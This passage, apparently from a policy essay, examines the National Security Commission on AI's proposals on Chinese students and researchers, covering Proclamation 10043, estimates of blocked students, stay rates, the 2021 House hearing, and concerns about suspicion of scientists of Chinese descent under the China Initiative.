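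Nothing in the two Blueprints prevents this. Neither defines its key term ("ties" in chapter 14, "national security risk" in chapter 10) or specifies whether a student who passed the first check would be assessed on the same facts again.

A workable rule would need two definitions of "ties". Officials could use a broad one, including any degree from a listed university, to choose which applications to examine more closely. They would have to use a much narrower one to refuse applicants, limited to work in a defence laboratory, military funding, a duty to return to a defence employer, or concealment. The green-card check could then focus on what the person had done since arriving. Without the narrower definition, the special review would work like Proclamation 10043 but require more paperwork.

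The PIE News reported a similar case, that of a fifth-year doctoral student working on AI in transport who had been in the United States since 2018. After she visited her family in China, American officials refused her a visa to return because of Proclamation 10043. She had to continue her course remotely and could not complete the doctorate.

### How many students does the proclamation block?

The best-known estimate is from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) estimated that the order would affect 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. They had to guess how officials would apply the order, because it doesn't define "implements" or "supports" and the government was unlikely to publish its list of institutions.

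They assumed that it would cover 11 civilian universities under special export restrictions, including the Seven Sons. They used these universities' reports on what graduates do next to estimate that 2,847 of the 2019 graduates went straight to further study in the United States. Where a university reported only how many students went abroad, they assumed that 32 per cent of those students chose the United States, the average at the other universities. They treated the total as a minimum because it leaves out people who worked first and people whom officials would refuse because of an employer or a scholarship.

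The estimate includes students who would never apply because they expected a refusal, so it is a reasonable measure of the policy's effect but a poor measure of how many applications were refused. Caixin Global's *The Impact of US Ban on Chinese Researchers on International Study Plans* (2021) cited Chinese state media reports of more than 500 refusals by July 2021, and Zwetsloot and colleagues noted that the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 existing visas in the first four months. These numbers are compatible with the CSET range because they measure different things. The pandemic also disrupted travel in the same period.

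American officials preferred to compare the 3,000 to 5,000 students with all 370,000 Chinese students in the country, which gives about 1 per cent. The CSET paper compared them with the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start STEM graduate programmes each year and got 16 to 27 per cent. The paper's comparison is better because the order affects new graduate students, but its percentages may be too high, because the 2,847 students include people in every field and fewer than half of Chinese master's students in the United States study STEM.

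About three-quarters of the blocked students are probably heading for master's degrees, which would not qualify them for the commission's green card. The direct conflict between the two chapters is therefore smaller than it appears from the headline estimate. Of the 5,624 people with Chinese first degrees who earned American doctorates in 2017, 546 came from the 11 universities, and 517 of those took STEM doctorates. If they stayed at the usual rate, the United States would lose around 450 scientists a year under a complete ban. That would be a serious loss in a field as short of people as AI, but about nine-tenths of Chinese doctoral graduates would be unaffected.

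The estimate would grow quickly if officials added other elite universities such as Tsinghua. It also leaves out visiting researchers, for lack of data. This is a large gap because Zwetsloot argued that researchers generally pose more risk than students. By one estimate, about half of the PLA scientists who train abroad go as visiting scholars on short trips.

### Do Chinese graduates stay?

Much of the case for admitting Chinese students depends on the commission's figure that 85 to 90 per cent of Chinese doctoral graduates stay in the United States. The figure comes from an annual NSF census that asks new PhDs about their plans, and it covers graduates up to 2017. Plans can change, but studies of graduates' actual careers found similar rates. About 90 per cent of Chinese AI PhDs were still in the country after five years, as were about 85 per cent of Chinese science and engineering PhDs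 after ten.

The commission's evidence was good for its time but is now old. A ten-year rate published before 2021 covers people who graduated before Xi Jinping took power. All these figures also predate Proclamation 10043 and the pandemic, and they cover only people with doctorates.

Newer counts are less complete. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reported in 2025 that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still working at one. This is reassuring about established researchers, but they have the best jobs and often permanent residence, so it is weak evidence about what a student finishing a doctorate in 2026 will do. CNN counted at least 85 scientists who had left American posts for full-time jobs in China since the start of 2024, more than half of them in 2025. A news organisation's count mostly covers prominent people and misses junior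 researchers who leave quietly. It also gives no rate, and 85 is tiny compared with the 30,000 or more Chinese researchers who were in the United States around 2018.

Chinese student enrolment has also fallen, from nearly 300,000 in 2019 to 277,000 in 2024, according to USCET's *US-China Education Trust Responds to U.S. State Department’s Announcement to Revoke Visas*. (The figure of 370,000 for 2019 includes about 70,000 graduates on post-study work permits.) The decline reflects people who didn't come, for whatever reason, rather than people who left.

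In *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, a brief for the Quincy Institute, Simon (2026) worries more about replacement. Simon found "limited evidence" of large-scale additional investment and warned that the United States risked "capacity erosion rather than strategic gain". According to a chart in the brief, Chinese nationals have earned between 10 and 20 per cent of new American STEM doctorates since 2000. That share measures how much the United States depends on them, but it doesn't show how many later go home.

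None of this shows that the stay rate has collapsed, or that it is still 85 to 90 per cent. I would be reluctant to base a policy on that figure without a newer survey of recent graduates.

### What became of the proposals

The PhD green card came closest to becoming law in 2022. The Biden administration's U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 had included a version, as CSET noted, but that bill did not become law. In February 2022 the House passed the America COMPETES Act, which would have exempted STEM doctoral graduates from the green-card limits and created a visa for start-up founders. That summer Congress instead passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which contained neither provision. The proposal to double the number of employment-based green cards also failed. Most U.S. AI specialists with doctorates are foreign-born, and in March 2025 IFP's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) was still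 warning about growing waits for green cards.

The commission had more success where officials could act without Congress. The Biden administration kept the rule for foreign founders, and in January 2022 the immigration service published guidance on how STEM applicants could qualify for an O-1 visa. In January 2025 the service added examples from critical technologies. The guidance clarified the threshold but did not lower it, and applicants still had to meet three of the eight criteria.

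Biden did not replace Proclamation 10043 with the special review. The order has no expiry date and lasts until a president ends it.

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would aggressively revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Niskanen Center's *How Will Revoking Chinese Student Visas Actually Work* explained that under the proclamation, officials had been refusing people because of their university, whether or not their field was sensitive, whereas the new plan could reach anyone in a listed field. If the list covered all 18 of the government's critical technologies, the plan could affect more than 100,000 students. That figure is an upper limit based on the share of students who were in STEM in 2018–19.

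Trump soon backed away, saying in June 2025 that Chinese students were welcome as part of a trade deal. In August he spoke of admitting 600,000, more than twice the number then enrolled. The White House later said he meant two years of visas under existing policy. Also in August, his administration proposed limiting most student stays to four years at a time, reviving a plan that, as TIME reported, Biden had withdrawn in 2021. Most doctorates take longer than that, so doctoral students would typically have to ask for an extension partway through.

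Applicants from every country faced more scrutiny in 2025. The State Department paused student visa interviews while it reviewed how it vets applicants, and the government revoked more than 6,000 student visas, according to Steptoe's *Declining International Student Flows and American Soft Power*. Officials cited overstays and violations of American law, so the total is not a count of research-security cases or of Chinese students.

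In December 2025 Trump expanded a set of entry bans based on nationality. Stony Brook University's *Presidential Proclamation* lists Iran, but not China, among the countries whose citizens can't get student or research visas. Under these rules even an Iranian with no military connection is barred, while a Chinese applicant's chances depend mainly on which university she attended. The commission had wanted officers to examine applicants from both countries individually.

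## How did commissioners, universities and critics respond?

Four commissioners defended the final report at a joint hearing of two House subcommittees on 12 March 2021, eleven days after delivering it. Schmidt and Work appeared with Gilman Louie, who had worked on the proposals for protecting technology, and Mignon Clyburn, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission. The transcript, *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021), shows that most of the discussion was about the armed forces, 5G networks and a proposed academy for government technologists. Chinese researchers were discussed mainly when members asked about immigration and theft.

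Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, said the FBI had investigated more than a thousand cases of Chinese theft of American technology, and asked how to protect research. Schmidt answered that the country was "critically dependent upon foreign researchers and foreign graduate students". He said many of the top AI researchers were Chinese graduate students at American universities, and the United States had to keep attracting and retaining them. He wanted theft prosecuted as fully as the law allows. He added that "for Chinese students, for example, you could do investigations", and mentioned other checks without describing them.

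That last remark is less precise than anything in the report. The special review would select people by their ties to a military or intelligence institution, while Schmidt's example was Chinese students in general. He was speaking off the cuff and asked for more Chinese students in the same answer, but a Chinese student listening would have had some reason to worry.

Louie argued for open science. He said China knew it couldn't compete with the top 1 per cent of American AI researchers, so its strategy was to apply what Americans discovered. He credited American discoveries to people from many countries sharing their ideas, and asked Congress not to give up that advantage. Later he asked what the point was of leading in research "if the other guy can just simply steal it". Because universities can't easily defend themselves against a foreign state, he wanted the government to give them tools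 and information. He accepted that they could protect only what was most vital.

If China mainly applies published American discoveries, preventing theft won't stop it from doing so. Louie's position therefore depends on the United States gaining more from the people it attracts than it loses by publishing. That may well be true, but he gave no evidence of the size of the gain or the loss.

The members' contributions were uneven. Glenn Grothman, a Wisconsin Republican, asked whether immigrants should have to take a maths and science test. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, challenged Grothman to take one himself. Schmidt said the commission had no position on the idea. Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, read out the report's charge about taxpayers' money and its estimate of $300 billion to $600 billion. Louie answered Johnson's question about venture capital but did not challenge the estimate.

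### Who was the quantum physicist?

In his most quoted line, Schmidt answered a question about visas with the example of a gifted quantum physicist. He called it "stupid" for the United States to give such a man his whole training and then send him off to China to build a programme that rivals American military work, "which, indeed, is what we did". Neither Schmidt nor The Washington Times (2021), which reported the remark, named the physicist.

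The most likely candidate is Pan Jianwei, who leads China's best-known quantum research group. If Schmidt meant Pan, he was wrong about the main facts. Optica's *Jian-Wei Pan*, a profile by an international optics society, lists two degrees from the University of Science and Technology of China, a 1999 doctorate from the University of Vienna and a later post at Heidelberg, but no American training. No one expelled him, either. His Austrian mentor, Anton Zeilinger, told China Daily (2017), a Chinese state newspaper, that he had encouraged Pan to return to China because he saw a big opportunity for him there.

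Pan's career fits the commission's argument less well than Schmidt's account of it does. China Daily dates his return to 2001, when he set up a laboratory at his old university, but the Optica profile places him in Vienna until 2003 and then in Heidelberg, with a chair in China only from 2008. He seems to have worked in both places for several years, much like the part-time arrangements that the commission criticised in American universities. He also sent students to leading foreign groups, including some in the United States. "Fortunately, they later returned back to work in China," he told the Washington Post for *Chinese scientists are at the forefront of the quantum revolution* (2019). A green card might have kept a few of those students in the United States, but it would not have kept Pan, who was working in Europe.

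Schmidt may have meant one of the students, or someone else. The story fits Qian Xuesen much better, except that Qian was a rocket engineer. He trained at MIT and Caltech and came under suspicion as a communist in 1950. The US government kept him from leaving for five years, and he left for China in 1955. He later led the Chinese missile programme.

### What Work said, and what he didn't

Work said much less than Schmidt about Chinese researchers. At the hearing he spoke mostly about getting AI into military use by 2025. He named three sources of talent: Americans trained at home, people attracted from around the world, and people already in government. He left the detail on attracting people from around the world to Louie and Clyburn. When a member asked how to explain the threat to voters, Work called a technological competition "a values competition at its core" and pointed to surveillance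 and the suppression of minorities in China.

Work also answered a written question from Representative Seth Moulton about balancing protection against collaboration with allies. "We cannot do just one or the other; we must do both," he wrote. The collaboration he described was with allied and like-minded countries, so his answer was not a defence of working with Chinese scientists.

The four witnesses also submitted *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021), in which they called for "nuanced risk assessments" and stricter visa vetting in the same sentence. The testimony presents the full commission's position, so it reveals little about Work's own views.

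Work's bluntest statement on Chinese research predates the commission. In June 2018, Google employees had just forced the company out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to sort drone video. Work complained that the same employees were silent about Google's new AI centre in China. He predicted that the Chinese military would use any work done there, according to Defense One's *Google's Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018). C4ISRNET (2018), a defence technology publication, reported his prediction as being that the work would go to the Chinese government first and end up with the military.

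Google denied working with the Chinese military. Elsa Kania, then at the Center for a New American Security, saw no definitive public evidence that Google's activities in China had directly helped Chinese military technology, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*. Work based his prediction on the policy of military-civil fusion, which was far from complete in practice. In those remarks, he criticized an American company's laboratory in China and said nothing about joint university research or Chinese students in America.

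### Schmidt before and after the report

Schmidt had taken his position well before the final report. In October 2019, at a Stanford event, he said the China problem was solvable because "we need access to their top scientists", according to Slashdot's *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Says Curbs on Chinese Hiring Hurts Tech*. In June 2020, weeks after Trump signed Proclamation 10043, he said that restricting Chinese students' access to universities was "against our own self-interest". According to Defense One's *Chinese Students Are Key to US National Security, Eric Schmidt Says* (2020), his reasoning was partly military: he said the armed forces build very little themselves and their contractors are short of people.

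He gave a further reason a month later, in a discussion published as Brookings' *Reorienting National Security for the AI Era* (2020). He argued that knowledge of algorithms had spread so widely that if the United States set up a secret AI laboratory like Los Alamos, an equivalent group elsewhere would soon be doing the same research. Work agreed that controls on software would be very difficult and would hurt American competitiveness. They were talking about export controls, but the argument also applies to people, because a country that can't keep its algorithms to itself has more reason to employ the people who will write the next ones.

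Schmidt also had a personal interest. He told the 2021 hearing that he had benefited from skilled immigration, because immigrants had founded companies he worked for, and that he still owned a lot of stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company. The case for admitting scientists doesn't depend on his motives, though a technology investor would be expected to support it.

He kept making that case after the report came out. In May 2021, in Brookings' *A National Strategy for AI Innovation*, he again asked for national security visas and skilled immigration. That October he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank run by the commission's former executive director, to continue the commission's work on technology competition. In July 2025 he told a conference in Shanghai that the United States and China should cooperate on AI. That is friendlier in tone than the commission's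 report, though cooperation between two governments on a technology's risks is different from admitting students or sharing a laboratory.

### Universities and analysts

The first outside reactions came before the commission voted. Tobin Smith, a vice president of the Association of American Universities, told Reuters, in a story that Inquirer News carried, that universities had struggled to assess risk and welcomed the blueprint. The commission was offering universities help, but when Congress was considering penalties in 2025, the association opposed the SAFE Research Act.

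Emily Weinstein of CSET raised the hardest practical problem, which was how to define a defence-affiliated institution. Some Chinese universities clearly belong to the military system, but many links to it are less clear. Louie wanted to avoid a "sledgehammer approach" and thought a database would let officials judge individual cases instead of imposing bans based on affiliation alone.

But Weinstein's question has to be answered first, because someone must decide which institutions go into the database before anyone can use it to judge a case. Hurried readers may also treat every entry as a ban. The Pentagon's own list similarly began as an aid to reviewing proposals and later became a bar on funding.

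Think tanks tended to praise the half of the report that matched their own interests. In *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI*, published on 4 March 2021, the Lincoln Network, a technology policy group, endorsed the research-protection measures, the database and the stricter visa vetting (Foundation for American Innovation, 2021). Its only reservation on this subject was about a Homeland Security cybersecurity programme with a mixed record, and it didn't mention the green cards. On the same day, Bassler and Schramm (2021), in *Starved for Talent*, urged Congress to adopt the talent proposals "fully and aggressively" and imagined an American "Million Talents" programme to outdo China's Thousand Talents. They didn't mention the special review.

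Washington took the report as a whole seriously. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, said in The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022) that it was not one of those government reports that get ignored. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, told the May 2021 Brookings event that at least 20 of the commission's recommendations were already in the defence act for 2021. Congress had passed that act before the final report appeared, so her count does not show whether lawmakers supported the report's university proposals.

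### Critics who wanted tougher or looser rules

Most of the sharper criticism targeted American policy in general. Before the NSCAI reported, another congressional body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, had warned that American law on transferring scientific knowledge rested on "potentially outdated assumptions", according to the South China Morning Post. It thought the law took too little account of how closely American and Chinese universities collaborated on sensitive research. This criticism went further than the NSCAI, which left the 1985 rule on fundamental research alone. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, went further still with a 2020 bill that would essentially have barred Chinese graduate students from scientific and technical subjects.

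By 2026, critics who wanted tougher measures were also questioning those responsible for research security. In a letter of 10 March, John Moolenaar alleged that several recipients of National Science Foundation money for research security had worked with scholars linked to the PLA, according to FDD's *Recipients of Federal Research Security Funding Partnered With Chinese Military Universities* (2026).

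Simon, by contrast, criticized officials in Washington for asking only whether American universities trained China's talent. He argued that they should also ask how much the United States has gained from four decades of exchange and what it would lose by ending it. The commission agreed that the United States gains from Chinese students, but it was more suspicious of joint research.

In *Visas for Chinese students*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist in Austin, Texas, describes a gifted Chinese student whom the United States kept out but still helped to train, almost the reverse of what happened with Schmidt's physicist. The student wrote to Aaronson in the autumn of 2021, and Aaronson invited him to spend a semester with his group. The student applied for a visa, never heard back, and did an excellent project over Zoom from China. Because of that failed application, Aaronson expected officials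 to refuse him again if he tried to come for a doctorate in quantum computing.

### Suspicion of scientists of Chinese descent

The most serious objection is that research-security measures make people distrust scientists because they are Chinese. Louie himself raised it, telling Reuters that some university presidents, nervous and without guidance, had kept Chinese nationals off all research projects. He said that distrusting a colleague "because you're ethnically Chinese" was "a big issue with me". He hoped better information would help, since a university that can check an institute has less reason to avoid everyone from China.

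Qiaojing Ella Zheng, president of the Chinese American Lawyers of the Bay Area, was less hopeful. She told Reuters that the commission's planned measures seemed fine on paper, but that the problem always came in implementation and enforcement. Kania had raised a similar concern in 2020 about how officials would apply Proclamation 10043, a presidential order. She thought it reasonable to refuse visas to current affiliates of Chinese military universities, but warned that prejudice could taint even a justified and targeted measure.

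They had a recent example in the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in 2018 to counter Chinese threats to national security. In 2020 federal agents arrested at least five Chinese researchers for visa fraud, accusing them of hiding ties to the Chinese military. Three worked in medicine, at Stanford and at the University of California's San Francisco and Davis campuses. The others were a mathematics researcher at UCLA and a doctoral student in AI at Indiana University. The Stanford researcher's lawyer said she had come to do work that would have helped stroke victims.

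Prosecutors dropped all five cases in July 2021, shortly before the first trial was due. By then, FBI analysts had questioned whether the visa form's question about military service was clear enough for medical scientists at military universities and hospitals. The commission's proposed entry ban for hiding an affiliation would have the same problem if the form didn't define "affiliation".

Cases about grant disclosure had mixed results. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, in December 2021 for lying about his part in the Thousand Talents program. A month later prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen, a Chinese-born engineer at MIT. The Justice Department closed the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no sign that bias drove the prosecutions, but accepted that grouping cases under China's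 name had helped create a harmful perception that the department treated people with Chinese ties differently. The House passed a bill in September 2024 to create a successor called the CCP Initiative, but the Senate did not pass it.

The Committee of 100 (2021), an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, publicised a report that September which concluded that the United States was unfairly targeting Chinese people over industrial espionage. Two surveys asked scientists how they felt:

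- Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li surveyed 1,949 scientists at leading American research universities in 2021, for the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100. About 51 per cent of those of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about US government surveillance, compared with 12 per cent of the others.
- Yu Xie and colleagues, in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese origin between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more.

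Worried people may be more likely to answer such surveys, and thinking about leaving is very different from leaving. The first survey is better evidence because it had a comparison group, and self-selection would have to be far stronger among Chinese scientists to produce a gap that wide. Neither survey measured reactions to the commission's proposals, but both suggest that careless enforcement could do harm. The finding on grants is especially relevant, since a scientist who stops applying also stops doing research for the government.

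The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found similar feelings among Chinese AI researchers, many of whom said their work was viewed with suspicion. Long visa renewal delays also left students unsure whether they could finish their degrees. Carnegie noted that people return to China for varied and often personal reasons. The Guardian reported on Zhu, a prominent AI scientist who left UCLA for Beijing in August 2020 after 28 years in the United States. Advocates of openness see his departure as the kind of loss they have been warning about, while members of Congress wanted to know about the Pentagon and university money that had supported him.

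Supporters of the commission's approach can reply that disclosure rules apply to everyone who seeks federal research money, wherever they were born, and that the commission also proposed appeals. This is a good answer to the charge that the rules themselves discriminate, and Lieber's conviction shows that prosecutors sometimes enforced them against scientists who were not of Chinese descent.

It's a weaker answer to Zheng. A scientist who grew up in Beijing will usually have more Chinese ties to report than one from Ohio, and so more chances to make an honest mistake on a form. Investigators also choose whose forms to check. The right to appeal against a database entry would belong to the listed organisation, which is little help to a former student whom a visa officer or a cautious dean has turned away because of the entry. Agencies could test how fair their enforcement is by publishing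 how many researchers they investigate, by national origin, and how many of those investigations find nothing wrong.
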